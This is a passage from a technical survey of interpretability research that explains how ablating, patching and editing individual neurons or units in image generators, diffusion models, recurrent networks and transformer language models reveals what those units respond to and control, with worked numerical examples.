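Single units did better in *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020). StyleGAN2 converts its random input into style parameters, each of which scales the strength of one channel. Changing a parameter is milder than forcing an activation to a fixed value, because it turns the channel up or down across the whole picture and preserves the spatial pattern in its feature map.

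The face generator has 6,048 style parameters for its feature maps. Wu and colleagues looked for those with a local effect by computing how sensitive each part of the picture was to each parameter, then comparing the most sensitive area with regions such as hair and mouth. They counted a parameter as local if the same region was the most affected in a majority of 1,000 pictures, and at least twice as often as any other region. They found 1,871 local parameters, or 30.9% of the total. The figure was 15.3% for a car generator and 7.8% for a bedroom generator, so faces are a favourable case.

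They also searched for parameters that control 26 facial attributes. For each attribute, they took 1,000 pictures that showed it clearly and ranked the parameters by how consistently their values differed from the average. They then changed each of the top 30 and inspected the results. For 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair, at least one parameter changed the attribute without obvious side effects. In 14 of those 16 cases, the top-ranked parameter did so.

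No single parameter worked for the other ten, such as "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Many of these combine separate features. Making a face look younger, for example, requires changing several features together, such as wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which each have their own control. For at least two of the ten, arched and bushy eyebrows, the search missed controls that the test for local effects found.

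Even the successful controls don't correspond one to one with the named attributes. Parameter 479 in layer 12 controls both black hair and blond hair, so it presumably controls how dark the hair is. Bangs have eight controls, and three of them also control a receding hairline. The people who inspected the pictures judged that individual units controlled specific visible features well, which is evidence that changing one parameter is enough to change an attribute. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the generator could still produce grey hair with the grey-hair channel removed.

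### Concept neurons in diffusion models

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. The same network runs at every step, so an edit to a unit takes effect repeatedly as the image forms. Papers on diffusion models also use the word "neuron" less consistently.

In Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, a "concept neuron" is a single weight in the attention layers, which bring information from the prompt into the picture. The concept is a particular subject, such as one person's cat, from a few photographs. The procedure defines a loss L that is low when the model reproduces this cat on request and still draws other cats normally. A weight θ counts as a concept neuron if

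θ × ∂L/∂θ > 0,

which means that moving the weight slightly towards zero reduces the loss. The full method adds up this quantity at several values of the weight and keeps the weights whose total exceeds a threshold.

Setting these weights to zero makes the cat appear, the opposite of what ablation did in the church generator. This follows from the definition, because the procedure selects weights whose reduction helps to produce the cat. About 1.3% of the attention weights were enough for one subject. The result shows that deleting selected weights can adapt a model to a new subject, but not that those weights previously represented the cat, which the model may never have seen.

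Liu and colleagues combined the set for a cat with the set for a wooden pot and got both in one picture. In the layer they examined, the two sets shared only 2.42% of their weights, which may be why they combined so well. But searching for both subjects together produced a set that shared only 53.27% of its weights with the combined one. Different sets can apparently have much the same effect, so it is harder to call any one of them *the* neurons for the cat.

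*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) is closer to the original removal experiments because it sets the activations of selected neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to zero. Turning off 23 "Van Gogh" neurons removed the painter's style but also changed unrelated concepts, so those neurons were not specific to the style. The model could still generate dogs with all 14 "dog" neurons off, so those neurons were not necessary for generating dogs. The paper concludes that information about a concept is spread across the network, and it retrains the model at the selected neurons instead of using them as switches.

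The side effects may occur because the sets of neurons selected for different concepts overlap. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that different prompts select many of the same neurons, and excludes these general neurons before assigning any to a concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares the neurons selected for 40 concepts using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. Some pairs of concepts from different categories reached 0.71, which means two sets of 100 neurons would share about 83. The paper therefore recommends retraining the selected neurons rather than zeroing them, although overlap alone doesn't show how much damage zeroing would do.

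*ActErase* (2026) replaces activations with those from a run on another prompt. It reports that this removes concepts more precisely in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, than in the attention layers. This supports editing a chosen part of the network, but replacing many activations together gives little evidence about any single unit.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes that concepts depend more on the directions of neurons' weights than on their size. Halving the weights that carry the prompt into the image barely changed a generated cat, while slightly rotating the same weights visibly changed its appearance. This is weak evidence against switching units off, because the demonstration covers only one concept and halving every weight keeps the neurons in proportion to one another, which switching off a chosen few does not. It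 does fit the watermark result, where the most precise edit also used a direction across many units.

Other recent methods edit learned features instead of the model's own units. *CASL* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and then combines selected features into a direction for each concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) finds the learned features that respond to a concept in the prompt and redirects them to produce the output of an empty prompt. Both methods still involve changing something inside the network and looking at the resulting image, but editing the features can reveal something about the generator only if the second network represents the original activations accurately.

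## Applying the method to neurons in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position in the text, it outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. An experimenter can force a unit in the model to a chosen value and see how the probabilities change, much as forcing a unit in a GAN shows how the picture changes. However, a language model's units work differently from a GAN's channels, text has no segmentation map, and every unit has a separate activation at each token.

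### The neuron and its write vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token of the text, and each layer adds to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines its value after a layer as its value before the layer plus the outputs of the layer's attention block and MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary to get the logits.

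Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP block. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token and each of the 12 MLP blocks has 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. If x is the vector that enters the block, neuron j has the activation

a_j = GELU(k_j · x + b_j)

and the block adds this to the residual stream:

a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_3072 w_3072 + b

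The read vector k_j determines which inputs activate the neuron strongly. The write vector w_j is a fixed list of 768 numbers, which the block multiplies by the activation a_j and adds to the residual stream. Setting a_j to zero therefore removes exactly a_j w_j from the residual stream at that token. The same equation in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the constant b remains even when every neuron is set to zero.

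GELU is a smooth curve that stays close to zero for negative inputs, never falling below about −0.17, and roughly equals its input for large positive inputs. So a GPT-2 neuron either adds its write vector or does very little.

Newer models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 use gated neurons, which have two read vectors. One gives a number called the gate and the other a number called up:

a_j = SiLU(gate_j) × up_j

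SiLU has nearly the same shape as GELU, but up_j can have either sign. With a gate of 3, SiLU gives 2.86. If up_j is 2, the activation is 5.7, and if up_j is −2, it is −5.7. The same neuron then adds 5.7 times w_j in one sentence and subtracts the same amount in another. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied gated neurons in Qwen3.6 and found that they have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Such a neuron has two "on" states with opposite effects. An experimenter who looks only at high activations, as GAN Dissection does, will miss one of them.

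The coordinates of the residual stream could also serve as units, but they are a more arbitrary choice than neurons. Apart from details of normalisation, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it gives a model with the same outputs. Neurons can't be rotated in this way, because GELU or SiLU acts on each one separately. This may be why Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer neurons than coordinates of the MLP output to reproduce how Llama 3.1 makes verbs agree with their subjects.

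### Keys, values and promoted tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues interpreted the MLP block as a memory. In this view, each neuron's read vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and its write vector is the value that the block retrieves when the key matches. They tested both parts of this idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles.

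For the keys, they took 160 random neurons, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the passages often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes. One neuron responded to "press" both in passages about video games, where players press buttons, and in passages about news conferences. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

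For the values, they multiplied each write vector by the output matrix, as if it were the final residual stream. This ranks the vocabulary by how much the neuron would raise each token's score. They then checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the passage with the neuron's highest activation. It almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. A random guess would match 0.0004% of the time, so keys and values are clearly related, but even in the upper layers the top token did not match for more than 96% of neurons.

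Single neurons also rarely determine what a layer predicts. On a typical token, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons had nonzero activations. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token matched none of its neurons' top tokens.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out a neuron's direct effect on the prediction. If e_t is the row of the output matrix for token t, the neuron changes that token's logit by a_j (e_t · w_j). Suppose e_t · w_j is 0.5 for "coffee" and −0.5 for "which". An activation of 2 raises the first logit by 1 and lowers the second by 1, which multiplies the odds of "coffee" against "which" by e², or about 7.4. This calculation leaves out how later layers respond to the change.

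Graduate students could assign 37% of the top tokens for GPT-2's neurons to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Geva and colleagues also looked at the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer of a larger GPT-2 model. When a token rose to first place, the strongest push in its favour averaged 8.5 and the strongest push against it averaged 4.9. When a token lost first place, the two were similar, at 4.0 and 3.6, so it had fallen mostly because other tokens were promoted. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks work mainly by promoting tokens. For a gated neuron, researchers have to read both ends of the token ranking, because a negative activation promotes the tokens at the bottom.

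The 2022 paper also includes an insertion experiment. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and set their activations to 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of continuations that an automatic classifier rated toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. With ten neurons chosen by the classifier instead, it fell only to 52.7%. Activating the hand-picked neurons also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. An insertion experiment like this tests only whether the neurons are sufficient to make the text less toxic.

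### Measuring the effect on text

Instead of counting tree pixels, experimenters working on text usually measure the probability of a particular token, the logit margin, accuracy on a task, or someone's judgement of the generated text. The logit margin is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a chosen alternative.

Suppose a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The table shows made-up numbers for the effect of ablating each of three neurons.

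| Neuron ablated | Probability of "are" | Probability of "is" | Logit margin | Prefers "are"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | Yes |
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | Yes |
| B | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 | Yes |
| C | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.08 | No |

Neuron A seems to affect whether a verb comes next, not whether the verb is plural. Someone who measured only the probability of "are" would see it halve and might call A a plural neuron. Measuring the logit margin avoids this mistake because the margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and ablating A changes both by the same factor. But the margin would also stay at 1.39 if an ablation reduced both probabilities to almost nothing and the model continued with an unrelated word such as "banana".

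Accuracy, which here means whether the model prefers the right verb, misses most of B's effect. Ablating B removes nearly all of the margin but doesn't change the answer. Ablating C reduces the margin only slightly more, but this is enough to change the answer. Over many similar sentences, accuracy would therefore make B look harmless and C essential.

Some concepts can't be reduced to a choice between two tokens. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that contribute to storytelling. In Llama 3.1 8B, they selected 4,157 neurons, 0.9% of the total, whose average activation was higher in more story-like passages. Ablating these neurons tended to worsen next-token prediction more when a passage was more story-like. The correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.01 for random sets of the same number of neurons.

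They also ablated features from sparse autoencoders and had two other language models rate the generated text. The text was rated less story-like than after random ablations, but its overall quality also fell, so the lower rating may partly reflect bad writing. Changes in length and repetition alone could not explain the drop. The same ablations harmed story completion more than random ones did, but had mixed effects on tests of whether the model prefers false or unsupported statements. Conclusions about what a set of units does can therefore depend on the measure used.

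The effect of an edit is harder to isolate in generated text. Once the edited model picks a different token, it continues from a different text, so later differences come partly from the changed text and partly from the edit itself. Measuring next-token probabilities on a fixed text avoids this problem but gives little information about what the edited model would write.

### Choosing the tokens

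A neuron has a separate activation at each token, so the experimenter has to choose which tokens to intervene on, just as GAN Dissection chooses cells of a feature map.

The choice of token at which to switch a neuron limits which effects are possible. In "The nurse said that", a neuron at "nurse" can affect the next pronoun only if an attention block in a later layer carries the change forward. A neuron in the last MLP block has no attention block after it, so it has no effect on the pronoun at "nurse", although the same neuron might have a large effect at "that".

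Forcing a neuron on or off at every token avoids having to choose which tokens to change, but may combine several effects. If a neuron responds to plural subjects at one token and closing brackets at another, ablating it everywhere removes both effects. Averaging activations across a passage, as Liu and colleagues do to select neurons, can also hide a neuron that matters at a single token. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 at one token and 0 at 99 others has an average of 0.1.

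Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two units. About 200 of these units were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb form, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The number of distinct neurons could be smaller. Treating each token position separately works well here because the test sentences follow templates, so the subject is always in the same place. In ordinary text, the experimenter needs another way to find the subject.

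### Experiments on recurrent networks

Researchers were forcing the values of units in language networks before transformers became standard. Most of these were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a state vector from each step to the next. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes this state as the model's longer-term context. A unit is one coordinate of the state. In an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, learned gates control what each unit keeps and what it overwrites.

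Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time. When they used its state to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a single unit gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096. They then fixed this unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews, and the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative. Some negative reviews still contained positive sentences, which Radford and colleagues suggest may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. They give sample reviews but no success rate, and they did not ablate the unit to test whether the network needs it to express sentiment.

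In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated each of the 1,300 units in a two-layer LSTM in turn by setting it to zero. They measured accuracy as how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so chance is 50%. Ablating either of two units reduced accuracy noticeably more than ablating any other. In the table, a dash means a reduction of less than 10%.

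| Sentences like | Accuracy, no ablation | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets" | 100% | – | – |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters for verb agreement when the subject is plural, and unit 988 when it is singular. Both matter mainly when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. Testing only on the mixed set of real sentences would have found unit 776 but missed unit 988.

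Ablating any single unit did little damage to performance on the easy sentences. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that track whether the most recent noun was singular or plural, and ablating all ten together did harm performance on these sentences.

They also looked at the weights, which suggest how the two number units could carry the subject's number past another noun, as the ablations indicate they do. To do this, a unit has to keep its old value and block new input. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the main verb, and its exceptionally strong connections to both number units make them do this.

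Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, studied LSTMs that translate United Nations documents. (Anthony Bau is not the David Bau of GAN Dissection.) They ranked units without labels, assuming that important units would have close counterparts in separately trained networks. Setting the top 50 of 500 units to zero lowered BLEU, a score for how well a translation matches a human reference, by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50.

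They then tried to change the tense, number or gender of single words. For tense, they found the unit that best predicted the tense of the translated word and calculated its average activation for past and for present. They used these two averages to choose a new value for the unit, sometimes well outside the range between them, and applied it only at the relevant word of the English sentence. Changing this one unit turned past into present 67% of the time and present into past 49% of the time. The best success rates for number and gender were 37% and 21%, both from changing five units.

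An attempt counted as a success if the aligned word in the translation had the desired property. This measure doesn't reflect translation quality. Pushing the unit for number too far turned "the interested parties" into the Spanish "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", nonsense but correctly singular. Anthony Bau and colleagues therefore also tracked BLEU, which fell by about 2 points at the best setting for tense.

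### Causal mediation analysis

Zero or an average may not be a fair substitute for a unit's activation. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) instead used the neuron's activation on a second prompt. Mediation analysis comes from fields such as medicine. A drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator, and the analysis separates its part of the drug's effect from the rest. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron as the mediator between a prompt and a model's choice of pronoun.

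After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a higher probability than "he". Vig and colleagues measured this with the ratio

y = P(he) / P(she),

where 1 means no preference. They then changed "nurse" to "man". Let y(text, z) be the ratio for a given text when the neuron has the value z, and let z_nurse and z_man be the values it takes on the two prompts. The three effects are:

total effect = y(man, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

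direct effect = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

The direct effect changes the word but holds the neuron at its old value. The indirect effect keeps the word and changes only the neuron. Here is an example with made-up probabilities:

| Text | Neuron value | P(he) | P(she) | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | z_nurse | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | – |
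| man | z_man | 40% | 5% | 8 | Total: 31 |
| man | z_nurse | 39% | 6% | 6.5 | Direct: 25 |
| nurse | z_man | 12% | 32% | 0.375 | Indirect: 0.5 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 25.5, less than the total effect of 31, because in a nonlinear network a neuron's effect can depend on the rest of the input. The neuron's share of the total also depends on the scale used to measure effects. Measured as a ratio, its indirect effect is 0.5 out of 31, or 1.6%. Measured in logit margins, it changes the preference by 0.41 out of 3.47, or 12%.

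Vig and colleagues averaged these effects over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112.3 in the small GPT-2, compared with 0.12 in the same network with random weights. They intervened only at the profession word, and by "neurons" they meant the coordinates of the word's vector at each layer, not the hidden units of the MLP blocks. Changing the 4% of neurons with the largest indirect effects matched the effect of changing all of them. Changing many of the others reduced the effect.

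This is the basis for their conclusion that few neurons carry gender bias. But 57% of the selected coordinates were in the embedding layer, where the word enters the network, or in the first layer after it. Replacing every embedding coordinate of "nurse" with those of "man" is the same as changing the word, so large effects there are unsurprising. These effects show where the network receives the word's identity more than where it associates nurses with women.

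The indirect effects of changing the coordinates one at a time added up to only 4.0, far below the joint effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues inferred that neurons amplify one another. But measuring effects as ratios may explain much of the difference. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.5 without interacting, their separate effects add up to 5, but their joint effect is 1.5¹⁰ − 1, or 56.7. If effects were measured in logit margins, the ten separate effects would add up to the joint effect. Vig and colleagues repeated several of their analyses with three other measures and reached similar conclusions, although the effects looked less concentrated in absolute terms.

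The indirect effect also differs from the average causal effect (ACE) in GAN Dissection. The ACE compares a unit forced on with the same unit forced off, using the same two values in every picture. The indirect effect compares an unedited run with one in which the neuron is given its value from another prompt, so the forced value changes from case to case. Researchers now use the term "activation patching" for this kind of copying. Its advantage is that the neuron always receives a value that some input produces, although the combination with the other activations may still be unusual.

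The disadvantage is that the result depends on the pair of prompts. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on both "nurse" and "man", its indirect effect is zero, even if the model can't produce a pronoun without it. Zeroing the neuron would reveal that the model needs it. The opposite error is also possible. Changing "nurse" to "man" removes a profession as well as changing the gender, so a neuron that responds to medical jobs could have an indirect effect on the pronoun without distinguishing men from women. Copying activations between "The man said that" and "The woman said that" would reveal this error, because the neuron's activation would be the same on both and its indirect effect would be zero.

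## Do neurons that respond to a concept also control it?

Testing every neuron in a large model takes a long time, so many investigators ablate only the neurons that respond to a concept. This saves time only if a neuron's response to a concept predicts its effect on that concept. The link was imperfect in the church generator, where the units that overlapped most with trees were not always the ones whose removal affected trees most. Studies of image classifiers and language models have tested the same link more widely.

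### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit in an image classifier was for one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

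They then set units to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the network's error on new pictures rose. They compared selectivity with this damage using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Pooling the layers may exaggerate that figure, because selectivity rises with depth while setting units to zero does more damage in early layers. Within the later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated. They also found no sign that selective units mattered more in a much larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

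Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods for understanding networks through such units "may be misleading". They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy across classes hides most of the damage from removing a unit. In a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. When units in the last convolutional layer were removed one at a time, more than half lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, but none lowered overall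 accuracy by as much as one point.

An example shows how both papers can be right. Suppose ablating unit A lowers accuracy by 40 points on two classes and does not affect the other 363, while ablating unit B lowers accuracy by one point on every class. Overall accuracy drops by 0.22 points for A and 1 point for B, so by that measure the unselective unit B is more than four times as important. Zhou and colleagues found in their own networks that the more selective a unit was, the less removing it reduced overall accuracy and the more it reduced accuracy on the class it affected most.

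When only the worst-hit of 365 classes is counted for each unit, some units will show a large drop by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and ablated single directions of the rotated version. This caused smaller worst-class drops than ablating real units.

They also tested whether a unit's responses predict which class its removal will damage most. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network and tested it on units from two others. Given a unit's selectivity for every class, the classifier predicted the right class 38% of the time, compared with 0.27% for random guessing among 365 classes. A unit's responses are therefore a useful guide to the effect of removing it, but the prediction was wrong for most units.

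Bau and colleagues took the opposite approach, first picking units by their effect and then looking at what they respond to. In their scene classifier, accuracy on ski resorts depended almost entirely on 20 of a layer's 512 units, and other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, close to chance, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Keeping only the 20 ski-resort units left the network of little use for other scenes, and its accuracy across all scenes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%.

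Units that were important to many classes also matched visual concepts more closely than units that were important to one class or none. This may partly explain why class selectivity was such a poor guide. A snow unit could help a network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so it would be only modestly selective for any one of these classes, even if it matched snow closely.

### Training networks without selective units

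Removing units one at a time can also understate the importance of selective units if other units carry the same information. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result when they removed units one at a time, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed many together. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that several units sometimes represented the same feature, and that some units mattered to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

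Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. It removes a unit from a network that developed with that unit present. They therefore changed the training, by adding a term to the quantity that the network minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a network trained on 200 classes of small photographs, α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy didn't drop back to its starting level until selectivity had fallen to 0.12. A second network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity was reduced to a twentieth of the normal value. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested,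 and at the highest setting the first network's accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty and still keep its selectivity by spreading each class-specific signal across several units, so that a weighted sum of them would recover it. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective weighted sums and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. The networks had apparently learned a different solution rather than just rotating the old one.

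None of this contradicts the finding about the bed unit. Zhou and colleagues showed that a particular trained network uses that unit to recognise bedrooms, while Leavitt and Morcos showed that another network, trained differently, can recognise its classes with far less selective units. The ablation results are the relevant ones for learning what a given network's units do, provided that the measure of damage is specific to the concept. The training results give reason to doubt that every network has such units. Because they concern selectivity for classes, they don't show whether a network could do without units for snow or wheels.

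### Information a network contains and information it uses

Radford and colleagues found a unit in a language model that responds to sentiment and can control it, but the network may not depend on the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated it, and Leavitt and Morcos describe the effects on performance as equivocal.

A common way to find units that respond to a property is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a network's activations. If a probe can tell from a verb's vector whether it is in the past or present tense, the vector must contain information about tense. But the 2018 survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* warned that the network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe finds.

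Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this on M-BERT, a multilingual transformer. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector at a given layer, not the hidden units of the MLP blocks. They used three methods to rank the coordinates for properties such as tense, number and gender. Two of the methods used probes. One ranked coordinates by the weights of a linear classifier, and the other added coordinates one by one to a classifier that assumes bell-shaped distributions. The third, called Probeless, used no classifier and ranked coordinates by how much their average differed between, for example, past and present verbs.

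Ablation gave nearly the same results for all the rankings. Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 coordinates to zero in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's output. The model only had to reproduce a word already in its input, so the remaining coordinates were probably enough to identify it.

They then shifted the top-ranked coordinates towards a different value of the property:

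new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new value − average for the old value)

The multiplier α was 8 for the top-ranked coordinate and decreased down the ranking. An edit counted as successful if the model output the same word with the property changed, such as "made" instead of "makes". In layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates for Spanish gender succeeded for 37% of words. Zeroing the same 50 never succeeded and changed the output for only 1% of words.

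The second probe did best at *predicting* a property from a few coordinates, but its ranking was usually the worst for *changing* the property. For grammatical number in Spanish, its ranking reached a success rate of 16% with 140 coordinates in the last layer, while Probeless reached 40% with 80. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with, but is not the same as, the information it uses.

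Their comparison favours Probeless, however, because Probeless picks the coordinates that the edit will move furthest. It selects those with the largest difference between two averages, and the edit moves each coordinate in proportion to that difference. The edit also uses a large multiplier. If a coordinate averages 0.2 for masculine words and 0.5 for feminine ones, a multiplier of 8 adds 2.4 and takes it far beyond either average. The experiment shows that later layers respond to large changes in these coordinates, but not that the coordinates' ordinary values determine gender.

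### Testing descriptions of neurons

Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write short descriptions, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the description's score was the correlation between those predictions and its real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the descriptions were true for 300 neurons that scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6% of all neurons.

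Neurons activated on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the words and phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, treating a faint response like a strong one. But the original score was too lenient, because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001", the ten passages will probably not include "2001", so the wrong description can score perfectly.

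Huang and colleagues then tested the neurons' effects. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They used tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. Within a layer or group of layers, they selected neurons using the GPT-4 descriptions, at random, or by the correlation between a neuron's activation and the relevant words in the test prompts.

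Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by correlation did far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

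The descriptions were one-line summaries of each neuron's strongest activations, so their failure is poor evidence that response and effect are unrelated. When Huang and colleagues measured response directly, on the words that mattered to the task, it predicted effect quite well for groups of hundreds of neurons. However, the correlation method had two advantages. It used the test prompts, and replacing much of the first layer's response to a word comes close to replacing the word, as with the embedding coordinates in Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias.

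Later work has changed how researchers describe a neuron's response. Tigges and colleagues found that gated neurons have much of their influence when their activations are strongly negative, so a description of these neurons has to cover those activations too. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) replaces the written description with a number and controls the prompts used to calculate it. To find neurons for the Python `for` loop, the method generates programs that contain such loops, with variable names, length and nearby code drawn at the rates found in real programs. A second set uses the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. The score is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets, divided by how much its activation usually varies. A neuron that averages 3.5 on loops and 2.5 on the other uses, with a usual spread of 0.5, scores 2.

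Repeating the procedure with fresh prompts shows how much of the score is noise. It also avoids judging a neuron by only ten passages, and it prevents a neuron that merely responds to the word "for" from being counted as a loop neuron. The score still measures only the neuron's response, so researchers have to ablate the neuron to learn whether the model uses it for loops.

### Neurons for a language

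The most extensive test of response against effect in recent models concerns human languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran Wikipedia text in seven languages, 100 million tokens of each, through several open models. For each neuron j and language k they recorded p_k, the fraction of tokens on which the neuron was active. They divided these fractions by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy of the result:

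entropy = −Σ p′_k log p′_k

The entropy is low if most of a neuron's activity occurs in one or two languages, and highest if it is equally active in all of them. Here are four made-up neurons, using natural logarithms:

| Active on | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 60% of tokens in every language | 1.95 |
| 60% of Chinese tokens, 2% in each other language | 0.75 |
| 3% of Chinese tokens, 0.1% in each other language | 0.75 |
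| 60% of Chinese and Japanese tokens, none in the others | 0.69 |

The second and third neurons have the same entropy because the score does not depend on how often a neuron is active overall. Tang and colleagues therefore excluded neurons that were rarely active. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language to be included. They then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

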